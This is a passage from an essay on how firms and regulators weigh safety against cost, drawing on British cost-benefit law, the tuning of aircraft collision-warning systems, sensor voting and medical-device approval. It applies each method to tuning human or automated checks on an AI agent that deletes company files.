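HSE's example of postponed production is oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform. The company can still sell it later, so it loses mainly the interest on the money. HSE ignores a firm's finances because it wants competing firms to face the same requirements. Otherwise, a struggling firm could expose its workers to risks that a richer competitor would have to remove.

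A firm must count the harm that a safety measure prevents, whoever would have suffered it, but only the costs that the firm itself bears. When a railway slows its trains for safety, passengers' lost time counts only if it leads to lost fares or compensation. Railways face this choice regularly, and Gilmartin's *Is there a balance between safety and costs?* describes a planning tool that informs decisions about speed restrictions in bad weather.

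Any money the measure saves reduces its cost. Say a measure costs £100,000, saves £40,000 in maintenance and prevents £20,000 of harm. Its net cost is £60,000, three times the benefit. Arup found that Network Rail's tool for level crossings instead added savings to the benefit, which in this example gives £100,000 ÷ £60,000, or about 1.7. With a factor of 2, the firm could refuse the measure under the first calculation but not the second. Network Rail has since developed a tool closer to the industry's guidance.

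A measure can also move risk from one person to another. HSE gives the example of a fan that clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them onto the public. The new risk reduces the measure's benefit. Similarly, the storage company's check could stop so many deletions that employees have to clear the junk by hand, and a tired employee could delete a contract by mistake.

### Why good practice comes first

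A firm can't use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid relevant good practice, meaning the established precautions that HSE recognises for a hazard. It may use other precautions only if it can show that they are at least as effective. HSE reasons that whoever established the practice already considered the risks, costs and technical feasibility, so each firm doesn't have to repeat the analysis.

Like a fixed limit, the rule also guards against self-serving estimates, because an inspector can check whether the plant has the standard safety equipment without disputing the company's estimate of the explosion rate.

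However, HSE warns firms not to assume that a practice is adequate just because it is common in the industry, and it expects them to review their precautions as technology improves. Firms also can't use a calculation to justify a risk in the unacceptable region or to avoid a specific legal duty. Explicit calculations are mainly for cases where no clear practice exists, which probably include many uses of AI agents.

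### Assessing each activity separately

ORR says firms must apply the test to the activity that could cause harm. If a precaution's cost is proportionate for one piece of equipment, the firm should adopt it and can't use the total cost of fitting it to many similar pieces as a reason to refuse.

Suppose a precaution costs £2,000 per machine and prevents £1,000 of expected harm at each. The ratio of cost to benefit is 2, so with a factor of 3 the firm must install it. A firm with 1,000 machines would spend £2 million and prevent £1 million of harm, so the ratio would still be 2. If firms could compare the cost for all their machines with the risk at only one, large firms could refuse almost any precaution.

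An average over the whole fleet can also hide the machines that most need the precaution. Suppose 50 old machines each have £5,000 of preventable harm and 950 new ones each have £100. The ratio for the whole fleet is about 5.8, so the firm could refuse the precaution everywhere. But the ratio is 0.4 for the old machines alone and 20 for the new ones, so the firm should protect the old ones. HSE likewise expects firms to consider individual locations when a measure would cost too much across the whole system. It also wants them to look at the whole system, because considering each hazard in isolation gives only a partial view of the risk.

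Firms do refuse safety measures under this test. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) describes how Network Rail responded to recommendations from accident investigators. After a collision near Salisbury, Network Rail decided that changing existing train-protection equipment was not reasonably practicable and wouldn't address the poor grip between wheel and rail identified in the investigation. After a derailment and a collision with a fallen tree, it accepted recommendations on managing trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost.

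### Disputes about the price

According to the Department for Transport's *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain in 2012*, the official values for road casualties have been based since 1993 on willingness to pay, which is how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

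The result is a price for small changes in many people's risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone may kill a particular person for £2 million. A firm that refuses to state a value still implies one whenever it turns down a safety measure, and may imply a very different one next time. A more serious problem is that poor people can't pay as much for the same protection. Using one average value for everybody avoids valuing rich people's lives more highly, but the average may still be wrong. Some organisations vary the value for other reasons. Arup reports that the Irish mainline railway triples it when the railway has the main duty of care, and halves it when the victim was acting illegally. Government departments also estimate the value of safety in different ways, and *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework for making consistent decisions despite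 this.

Another objection to a disproportion factor above 1 is that it wastes money. The chemical company might spend £93,000 to prevent £9,283 of expected harm, when the same money could prevent ten times as much harm if spent on measures that just break even. HSE replies that a bias towards safety partly compensates for imprecise estimates, and that errors do more damage where risks are high. HM Treasury similarly says in its *Green Book Review 2025* that a benefit below the cost does not automatically mean poor value, though the review is about public spending. I think a better reply is that a company that refuses a measure usually keeps the money, and the people at risk get nothing. The objection is much stronger if the money comes from a fixed safety budget, because spending it on one hazard leaves less for the others.

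HSE compares each option with the present situation, which can also lead to waste. On that basis, UKOPA's thicker pipe has a ratio of 24.9, so an operator with a factor of 25 would have to choose it. But compared with the slabs, the thicker pipe costs £15,625 more a year and prevents very few additional deaths, so the ratio for the extra protection is about 200. Comparing each measure with the next weaker one, as with the settings of the storage company's check, avoids this waste.

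Uncertain inputs are the hardest problem, since nobody can observe a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year at a single plant. HSE notes that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and it expects firms to test how much this would change the answer. Suppose a measure for the chemical plant costs £200,000. Its ratio of cost to benefit is about 21.5, well above 10. But if explosions are really three times as likely, the ratio is about 7.2 and the company should pay. Unless the company has already used a cautious estimate of the rate, the measure would have to cost more than about £280,000 for a refusal to be convincing. UKOPA's guide says that a firm should take precautions when it can't assess the benefit well enough to decide.

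### Declining a safeguard on an agent

The British test covers health and safety, so it wouldn't legally apply to the storage company's lost contracts. The company could still adopt the same reasoning. If an employee proposed that a person approve every deletion in the legal department's folders, a manager who wanted to refuse would have to justify the refusal, and the employee wouldn't have to prove that the safeguard is worth its cost.

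The manager would first check whether human approval is established good practice for files like these. If it is, the manager could refuse to require it only by offering something at least as effective, such as a recoverable trash folder with reliable backups. If there is no established practice, the manager would have to estimate the cost and benefit of requiring approval. The time employees spend on approvals counts as a cost. Leaving junk until Monday only postpones the work, so the only cost of the delay is extra storage. A tight budget would not justify going without approval. The benefit includes the harm prevented to customers and to the other parties to the contracts, minus the harm from any new mistakes by employees.

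The proposal covers only the legal department, so the manager also couldn't justify refusing it by arguing that approving every deletion in the company would cost too much. If the true number of lost contracts could be ten times the estimate, the manager would have to show that refusal still makes sense at that higher number.

The British rule ignores losses to other people, which makes it harder to apply to a developer that sells an agent to thousands of companies. If the developer adds a strict check, its customers bear most of the lost work, while the developer loses only some revenue. Under the rule, the developer would have to ignore nearly all the lost task performance. That may be fair when the check protects outsiders who gain nothing from the agent, but when the check protects the customers themselves, the rule could force on them a stricter check than they would choose. It makes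 more sense to count every task the check prevents, whoever bears the loss. Someone other than the developer should verify the count, because a developer that wants to avoid a safeguard has an incentive to exaggerate its customers' losses.

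## Tuning a warning system against its false alarms

Under the British test, a person weighs each safety measure once, before the firm installs it. A system that warns pilots of other aircraft must make a similar trade-off every second, because a needless warning disrupts a safe flight and a missing one can lead to a collision. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre working on the problem for the FAA, programmed the relative weight of the two errors into the software.

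### Alerts in safe airspace

A mid-air collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. Congress then required airliners to carry a warning system, which became the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and projects each aircraft's path in a straight line. If two aircraft would soon pass too close, TCAS gives the pilots an instruction, such as to climb, descend or level off. To choose the instruction, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilots take five seconds to react. It picks the direction that leaves more space between the aircraft, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that leaves enough.

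*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and their pilots follow its instructions.

However, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of the TCAS alerts recorded around busy US airports came during normal operations. Aircraft legally passing 500 feet above or below each other in good visibility accounted for 51% of all alerts, the ordinary traffic pattern around an airport for 15%, and approaches to parallel runways for 12%.

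Engineers define a conflict, or near mid-air collision, as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. TCAS is designed to always keep aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically, so it produces these alerts for many aircraft that would have missed each other anyway.

False alarms can also make flying less safe. Some operators turn off TCAS instructions during parallel approaches because the instructions come so often, so pilots also get none about a real threat. Hospitals have a similar problem with alarms that staff learn to ignore. Fixing TCAS was slow because its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules, and changing one can disrupt others. Its last revision, version 7.1, took nearly six years even though it changed little.

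### A price for each alert

For the successor, ACAS X, engineers stopped writing the rules by hand. They specify how bad each outcome is and how aircraft tend to move, and a computer works out when to alert. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, start with a very simple cost for each encounter between two aircraft:

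cost = C + λA

C is 1 if the encounter ends in a conflict and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the system alerts and 0 if it doesn't. λ (lambda) is the penalty for an alert as a fraction of the penalty for a conflict. Over many encounters, the average penalty is the conflict rate plus λ times the alert rate.

Suppose a more cautious version of the system alerts more often and has fewer conflicts. Its average cost is lower only if the conflicts it prevents outweigh λ times the extra alerts, which means:

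extra alerts ÷ conflicts prevented < 1/λ

The left side is the measured cost per harm prevented, counted in alerts instead of lost task completions. The right side is the exchange rate. At λ = 0.01, the designer accepts up to 100 extra alerts to prevent one conflict, and at λ = 0.1, up to ten. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below one in ten, so 100 alerts per conflict means more than 1,000 alerts per collision.

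### Deciding one second at a time

The cost function scores an encounter after it is over, but the system has to decide while the aircraft are still approaching. The engineers therefore describe the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- the states the aircraft can be in
- the actions available in each state
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
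- the cost of each step

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. For vertical instructions, ACAS X describes a state with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the instruction already in force. The engineers divide each variable into steps, such as 100 feet of altitude, so that the number of states is finite. The simplified model of 2010 had about 2 million states, and a realistic one may need 10 million.

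A method called dynamic programming then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state by working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. The penalty at that moment is 1 if they are in conflict and 0 otherwise. For each state one second earlier, the computer tries every action, averages the penalties of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adds λ if the action is a new alert. It records the action with the lowest penalty, along with that penalty. It then uses the recorded penalties to do the same for two seconds earlier, and so on back to the start of the encounter. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The aircraft's system looks up values in the resulting table of penalties once a second.

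This method can recognise when it is better to wait. In an invented example, another aircraft is climbing towards the pilots' altitude. The chance of a conflict is 3% if the system never alerts and 0.5% if it alerts now. In one second, the system will know whether the other aircraft is levelling off. There is an 80% chance that it will, and then the danger is over. If it keeps climbing, the chance of a conflict is 15%, and a late alert can reduce that only to 4%. At λ = 0.01, the three choices cost:

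- never alert: 0.03
- alert now: 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015
- wait, then alert if necessary: 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.01

Waiting has the lowest penalty because it avoids four alerts in five, although it raises the chance of a conflict from 0.5% to 0.8%. If λ were 0.001 instead, the penalty would be 0.006 for alerting now and about 0.008 for waiting, so the system should alert at once.

In the tables computed for ACAS X, the best action when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude is sometimes to wait and see which ends up higher. TCAS never does this. In the simplified model, the system also issues no alerts in the last five seconds, because pilots in that model take exactly five seconds to react and an alert would add the penalty λ without changing the outcome.

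The storage company's agent can safely wait much longer than an aircraft can. If its check is inconclusive for a file, the agent can leave the file in place until a program has searched for a second copy. A check that can only allow or stop a deletion rules out this easy third option.

### The curve and the choice of λ

Varying λ produces a trade-off curve, called a system operating characteristic curve. In the 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 encounters at each setting. They made the encounters unusually dangerous, so about 20% ended in conflict when the system never alerted. With a low enough λ, that share fell to about 1%, but the system alerted far too often. The trade-off was worse when the aircraft changed vertical speed more erratically, because that made conflicts harder to predict.

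No other way of deciding when to alert can beat this curve. For a given λ, dynamic programming finds the policy that minimizes the conflict rate plus λ times the alert rate. A policy with the same alert rate and fewer conflicts would make this sum lower, so no such policy exists. The same argument rules out a policy with the same conflict rate and fewer alerts.

The proof applies only inside the model, and only if the steps between states are small enough. With the steps used in 2010, the computed policy's conflict rate never fell below 0.6% in the calmest conditions, while simpler methods reached zero by alerting often enough.

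The engineers then tested the new logic in a more realistic simulation of 500,000 encounters, based on nine months of US radar data. They set λ to an arbitrary value of 0.1.

| System | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.311% |
| New logic, λ = 0.1 | 13.1% | 0.042% |
| TCAS | 51.1% | 0.017% |

Compared with no system, the new logic issued about 49 alerts for each conflict it prevented. TCAS prevented more conflicts, but each additional one took about 1,500 more alerts. Between these two systems, TCAS is the better choice only for someone who would accept that many extra alerts to prevent one more conflict.

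But a λ of 0.1 allows only ten alerts per conflict, and the new logic issued 49. Its average cost in this simulation was about 0.0135, compared with 0.0031 for no system at all, so by its own cost function it would have been better never to alert. The logic probably alerted too often because it assumed aircraft on converging paths would always meet horizontally, and so overestimated the danger. In the realistic simulation, many passed to one side.

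An exchange rate inside an automated system works as intended only if the system estimates risk accurately. Suppose the storage company sets its check to stop any deletion with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a contract. If the check overestimates every risk tenfold, it will stop any deletion whose actual risk is above 1 in 100,000. To find out which rate the check applies in practice, the company has to count blocked deletions and saved contracts.

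Few people can say how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one near-collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest that designers who find this difficult should choose the level of safety they want and then look for the λ that achieves it. Since a higher λ means fewer alerts, they would take the highest λ that still meets the safety level. If the requirement is a maximum rate of unnecessary alerts, they can use the curve to find the safest setting within it. (Some training methods for language models adjust a similar weight automatically to keep harm below a limit.)

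This replaces the exchange rate with a fixed limit on risk, which the system must meet however many alerts that takes. The designers can then use the resulting λ to see how many alerts they are accepting to prevent one more conflict. If reaching the safety level required a λ of 0.0001, the number is up to 10,000. They may decide that this is worth it, or that they set the level without realising how many alerts it would require.

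### Nine rounds of tuning

ACAS X needed more than one λ. Holland and colleagues describe how engineers tuned the system through nine versions in fifteen months. In each round they set the costs, computed a new table and tested it on more than 100,000 real encounters around 21 busy US airports. They estimated collision risk separately, from millions of simulated encounters. Then they compared the results with those of TCAS, listed the weaknesses and changed the costs.

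They required ACAS X to be "equal to or better than TCAS" on every measure, so nobody had to agree on how many alerts were acceptable to prevent one conflict. The penalties became settings to adjust until the results were good enough, and no longer reflected anyone's opinion of how bad an alert was.

The first three versions of ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often, and these instructions disrupt a flight more than others do. The engineers raised the penalty for every alert and added another that grew with the change in vertical speed the instruction required. As a result, ACAS X replaced many instructions to climb or descend with gentler ones, such as to level off, which the pilots often intended to do anyway.

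Reversals were a worse problem. The first version changed the direction of its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. An infinite cost works as a fixed limit because no reduction in other costs can offset it. A single cost function can therefore contain both exchange rates and fixed limits.

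| Measure | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48%, down from 3.60% |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | 28% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Instructions that later became stronger | 6% more |

The risk ratio is the chance of a conflict with the system divided by the chance without it. The paper gives the reduction in total alerts under ACAS X as 59% in its abstract and 50% in its results, so the safest claim is that ACAS X cut alerts by at least half.

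The last row of the table is an exception, since ACAS X did worse than TCAS on that measure. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest instruction that should work and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a strong instruction and relaxes it later, which happened more than 9,200 times in the recorded encounters, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. Pilots probably prefer the newer system's approach, but it takes judgement to recognise that its worse result on this measure comes from a better design.

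The cost function also leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust, because it gives the first false alarm the same weight as the thousandth. Suppose frequent false alarms led pilots to ignore one in ten necessary alerts, and ignoring an alert is as dangerous as never getting it. The TCAS risk ratio would rise from 3.6% to about 13%. A system with a risk ratio of 5% would then be safer if it alerted rarely enough that pilots always obeyed it.

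### Parallel runways

Tuning the penalties can't fix every problem. When Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a 2012 version of ACAS X, it gave 2,783 (38%) more instructions than TCAS during parallel approaches. In these approaches, aircraft landing on neighbouring runways fly close together on purpose, with little danger unless someone makes a mistake. The model behind ACAS X didn't explicitly include them.

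A higher penalty for alerts would have reduced the false alarms near parallel runways but also suppressed useful alerts elsewhere. The engineers instead computed a separate table for parallel-runway approaches. The pilots select the aircraft they are flying beside, and the system uses the special table for that aircraft and the normal table for all other traffic.

The storage company could do the same. If the legal department merges two archives, the agent may have to delete thousands of duplicate contracts, and a check tuned on ordinary nights would probably stop most of those deletions. An employee could select a special setting for that one job, which would be safer than loosening the check for every folder.

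### Better overall but worse in places

European officials later had to decide how to treat a new system that was better overall but worse on some measures. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), from Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compares TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. EUROCONTROL simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer instructions than TCAS. Its safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater when pilots followed the instructions, and about 47% greater when one of the two pilots didn't.

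However, TCAS was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a warning system. ACAS Xa also gave an instruction in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, and caused more large altitude changes.

EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa. It found that the safety loss at middle altitudes was about a tenth of the overall gain. In all the very close encounters without an instruction, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm from the lack of an instruction. EUROCONTROL also asked for monitoring in service, and for a warning in training material that pilots should not expect an instruction in every close encounter.

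This is closer to the French railway rule, which requires a new system to be at least as good in total, than to the rule the American engineers started with. A rule that forbids any loss becomes harder to satisfy with each added measure, because a new system will almost certainly be worse at something. A rule about totals avoids this problem, but it lets the risk rise for some people as long as it falls more for others. EUROCONTROL finds each loss, measures it and checks whether it does any harm, which seems a sensible compromise. A company that replaces one check on its agent with another could do the same.

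ACAS X is now in service but hasn't yet displaced TCAS. Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the rules still require TCAS, although the FAA has approved equipment for ACAS Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa was also approved for European airspace in March 2025, and that airlines are adopting it as they renew their avionics. In the United States, a House bill introduced in February 2026, *H.R. 7613* (2026), would set up a committee to make recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act section by section*.

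Only part of this method works for AI agents. Five variables are enough to describe two approaching aircraft, and years of radar data show how aircraft move. Nobody can list all the states of a company's computers or the probability of moving from one to another, so dynamic programming can't find the best policy for a check on an agent. The company can still use the tuning process: set a penalty for each kind of error, run the check on recorded cases, compare the results with those of the previous version and adjust the penalties.

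### Voting between sensors

Refineries and chemical plants use a simpler method that needs no model of how events unfold. Sensors detect signs of danger, such as rising pressure, and trigger an automatic shutdown. A needless shutdown, called a spurious trip, can stop production for hours or days. Engineers balance the risk of spurious trips against the risk of missing a real danger by choosing how many sensors must agree before the plant shuts down.

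Suppose each pressure sensor misses 2% of dangerous rises and reacts to 5% of harmless surges, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Sensors needed for a shutdown | Dangerous rises missed | Harmless surges that cause a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 2% | 5% |
| Either of two | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 3.96% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.73% |

If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, the system misses a dangerous rise only when both sensors miss it, so the chance of a miss is 0.02 × 0.02. But it avoids a spurious trip only when neither sensor reacts to a harmless surge, so the chance of a spurious trip is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95. If both sensors must agree, misses become more likely and spurious trips less likely.

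A plant with two sensors can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Using three sensors, any two of which can shut the plant down, makes both errors much rarer than using one, but it requires two more sensors than the single-sensor design, along with their maintenance.

### Two checks on one agent

The same arithmetic applies to checks on an agent. Claude Code's two-stage check blocks an action only when both stages flag it, like a plant alarm that requires two sensors to agree. Its slower review therefore reduced false blocks but let more hazards through.

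Suppose the storage company has a check that misses 10% of harmful deletions and blocks 2% of harmless ones, and it considers adding a second check with the same error rates. Assume their errors are independent. If either check can stop a deletion, together they miss 1% of harmful deletions and block 3.96% of harmless ones. If both must flag a deletion to stop it, they miss 19% and block 0.04%.

Two checks on an agent are unlikely to be independent, especially if both use the same language model. The chance that both miss a harmful deletion is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first has. If each check misses 10% of harmful deletions, and the second misses half of those the first misses, together they miss 10% × 50% = 5%. If the checks were independent, they would together miss only 1%. A second check that misses everything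 the first one misses adds no protection.

This can change whether the second check is worth having. Suppose the agent makes 30,000 deletions a month, of which about one would destroy a contract, and the company will give up at most 10,000 deletions to save a contract. Letting either check stop a deletion blocks about 588 more harmless deletions a month than using the first check alone.

| Errors of the two checks | Extra contracts saved per month | Deletions given up per contract saved |
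|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.09 | About 6,500 |
| Second check misses half of what the first misses | 0.05 | About 11,800 |

The company should add the second check if the errors are independent and leave it out if they aren't. (The second row assumes that the checks share missed hazards but not false blocks. If they also shared half of their false blocks, the cost would be about 6,000 deletions per contract, and the second check would be worth having after all.)

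The company therefore has to measure how much the checks' failures overlap. It can run both on the same set of deletions, some harmful and some harmless, and count the errors they share. Testing each check separately can't show how often they fail together, however many deletions the company uses.

Another option is to choose checks that rely on different evidence. For example, an ordinary program that searches for another copy of each file won't repeat a language model's misreading of the instruction, because it never reads the instruction.

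## Weighing benefit against risk in medical devices

British safety law requires a firm to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Medical device regulators instead weigh a device's risk to the patient against its benefit to the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this before a high-risk device goes on sale. Its current guidance, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), quotes the law, which requires the agency to weigh "any probable benefit to health" against any probable risk of injury or illness. The same person receives the benefit and bears the risk, as when a patient with a pacemaker gets a steadier heartbeat but also risks infection.

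### ISO 14971, step by step

Device makers manage risk with ISO 14971, an international standard. The current edition dates from 2019 and was confirmed in March 2025, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO 14971:2019*. A hypothetical pump that delivers a strong painkiller into a vein shows how the process works.

The maker begins by deciding which risks it will accept. RAPS, an association for regulatory staff, explains that senior management must define the policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. These criteria must be objective, but BSI's *Medical devices application of risk management to medical devices* points out that the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels. Suppose the maker will accept at most 5 serious overdoses per 100,000 patients.

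Next, the maker lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. One hazard is a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0, which the maker expects to cause 60 overdoses per 100,000 patients. That is far above the limit, so the maker has to reduce the risk. ISO 14971 puts safer design first, then protective features such as alarms, then warnings and training. A better keypad cuts overdoses to 20, and a screen that makes the nurse confirm unusual doses cuts them to 10. The maker must also check whether its changes create new hazards, since a confirmation screen could delay an urgent dose.

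The 10 remaining overdoses are the residual risk, and they are still twice the limit. If the maker can't practicably reduce them further, it has to show that the pump's medical benefit outweighs them. Suppose 79,000 of the 100,000 patients get good pain relief, and far fewer would with other treatments. The maker then has a reasonable case, but it has to argue it openly instead of quietly raising the limit to 10.

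The maker also evaluates all the pump's remaining risks together, because the risk from each of 50 hazards could be acceptable while the pump is still too dangerous overall. The Johner Institute explains that makers may use different criteria for the two evaluations. They use the criteria for individual risks to decide whether a hazard needs a control, and the criteria for the total risk to decide whether they can sell the device. They continue to monitor the device after selling it.

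### Safeguards that spoil the device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tells makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but only "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Without that condition, the best pump would be one that never delivers any drug. Suppose the pump's maker considers adding a very low maximum dose:

| Version of the pump | Patients relieved per 100,000 | Overdoses per 100,000 | Patients relieved per overdose |
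|---|---|---|---|
| Better keypad | 80,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Keypad and confirmation screen | 79,000 | 10 | 7,900 |
| Keypad, screen and low maximum dose | 40,000 | 7 | About 5,700 |

The maker has to add the confirmation screen because it reduces the risk and improves the benefit-risk ratio. The low maximum dose would prevent three more overdoses but leave 39,000 more people in pain, so the rule excludes it.

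This comparison leaves out the maker's costs. An annex to the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 allowed makers to consider cost when they decided how far to reduce a risk. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, that annex accounted for much of the difference between the standard and the older EU directive, and the 2019 edition dropped it.

A ratio can mislead, though. If the low maximum dose cut overdoses to four, the pump would meet the maker's limit, and the ratio would rise to 10,000. But preventing those six overdoses would leave 39,000 more people in pain, or 6,500 for each overdose prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad an overdose is compared with untreated pain, which a ratio doesn't measure. The regulation gives no formula, so a maker can make that comparison directly.

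### What the FDA weighs

The FDA doesn't use a formula either. Its reviewers consider what kind of benefit a device offers, how large it is, how likely patients are to get it and how long it lasts. They also consider how severe, likely and long-lasting the harms are, and they count false results from diagnostic tests as harms. Other factors are how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, what patients think of the risk, and whether measures such as training surgeons would reduce that risk.

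Approval can depend on what other treatments are available. One implanted heart monitor saved patients about three days in hospital, but implanting it took two days. Similar monitors offered the same benefit without an implant procedure, and the agency found the new one not approvable. If there were few or no alternatives, the agency would probably approve a hypothetical implant that gives 75% of patients a substantial benefit, even though 1% die from the surgery. That is about 75 patients helped for each death, which would be unacceptable for a mild complaint.

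The balance can change over time. The FDA warns that a decision about the only treatment for a disease may no longer be right once better ones exist.

A reviewer works through the questions in a fixed order:

1. Is there evidence of a benefit, and how uncertain is it?
2. Are the risks more than minimal, and how uncertain are they?
3. Do the benefits outweigh the risks on that evidence?
4. If that is unclear, do patients' preferences or a lack of alternatives change the answer?
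5. Would warnings, training or restrictions on use be enough?
6. Would collecting more data after approval be enough?
7. If not, would the device be acceptable for a narrower group of patients?

The law requires "reasonable" assurance that a device is safe and effective, so it always allows some uncertainty. FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) explains when the agency may accept more uncertainty. These circumstances include a large probable benefit, a serious disease with poor alternatives, a disease too rare for a large trial, and a good chance of resolving the uncertainty after approval.

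The FDA acknowledges that postponing evidence until after approval gives patients less reason to join a study, because they can already get the device without joining one. The agency is therefore more willing to wait for data when a patient registry already collects them, and it can withdraw approval if the maker doesn't provide them.

### How much risk patients will accept

The FDA sponsored a survey to find out how patients view the risks of weight-loss devices. RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* reports that the institute's researchers surveyed 540 obese adults using a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical devices that differ in weight loss, risk of death and other features. Most people can say which of two devices they would prefer, even though few can say what risk of death they would accept for a given weight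 loss.

Researchers then look for weights that best explain the choices. In a simplified version with invented weights, a device's score could be:

score = 0.1 × W − 100 × R

W is the percentage of body weight lost for five years, and R is the risk of death in percent. The higher a device's score compared with its rival's, the more likely people are to choose it:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

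A device that produces 15% weight loss with a 0.01% risk of death scores 0.5, the same as a risk-free device that produces 5% weight loss, so people would split evenly between them. The maximum acceptable risk is the risk that cancels the benefit. For 10% weight loss it is (0.1 × 10) ÷ 100, or 0.01%, where 0.1 is the score gained per percentage point of weight loss and 100 is the score lost per percentage point of risk.

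The real survey produced the same figure for that example. RTI International reports that to accept a 0.01% risk of death, risk-tolerant patients would want to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years, and more cautious patients would want to lose more. If 10,000 of the risk-tolerant patients took that risk, the expected number of deaths would be one, so their exchange rate is 10,000 successful treatments per death. In the FDA's hypothetical implant case, the rate was 75 per death. The diseases are different, but the contrast shows that a single exchange rate for "a death" could cover only a narrow range of cases.

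Respondents' answers are hypothetical, and people often struggle with very small probabilities. The researchers tested whether respondents reacted to the absolute size of a risk, and *Patients at the center of regulatory decisions* (2013) reports that the results indicated high-quality data. It also describes a spreadsheet the team built to calculate how much benefit a device needs to offset its risks.

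### The Maestro decision

The FDA soon had a chance to use the survey on the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to make people feel full sooner. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the FDA's summary of the device's trial, which assigned 162 people to the treatment and 77 to a sham device. The trial measured excess weight, meaning weight above a body mass index (BMI) of 25.

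| Target set before the trial | Result after 12 months | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group loses at least 10 percentage points more excess weight than the sham group | 8.5 points more (24.4% against 15.9%) | No |
| At least 55% of treated patients lose 20% of their excess weight | 52.5% | No |
| At least 45% of treated patients lose 25% of it | 38.3% | No |
| Fewer than 15% of treated patients have serious harm from the device, its implantation or the therapy | 3.7% | Yes |

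The Maestro missed both of its main effectiveness goals (the second and third rows formed one goal). The FDA approved it anyway in January 2015. According to Drug Discovery and Development, an advisory panel found that the 18-month results supported lasting weight loss and that the benefits outweighed the risks for the proposed patients. The gap between the groups had grown to 13.5 points by then, but only 72% of the treated group and 55% of the sham group remained in the data. The Hospitalist adds that panelists cited the safety result and said the device helped some people.

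The agency also considered the survey, which showed that some patients would accept the risks of such an implant for the weight loss it offered. RTI International says it isn't possible to tell how much this evidence influenced the agency's decision.

A rough calculation suggests that the survey alone can't have made the case for the Maestro. The average patient in the trial had a BMI of 40.9, so about 39% of their body weight was excess. The treated group therefore lost about 9.5% of body weight and the sham group about 6.2%, so the device accounted for only about 3.3%. Risk-tolerant patients in the survey wanted a loss of about 10%, lasting five years, in return for a 0.01% risk of death. The trial also couldn't show that the Maestro's risk was that low. None of the 233 people implanted died, but that result is statistically compatible with a true risk as high as 1.3%. The survey is better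 evidence that some patients would reasonably choose the device than that the average patient should.

Healio (2015) reports that the FDA required the maker to follow at least 100 patients for five years. The targets set in advance didn't bind the agency, but they were still useful because anyone could see that the device had missed them, and the FDA had to explain why it approved the device anyway.

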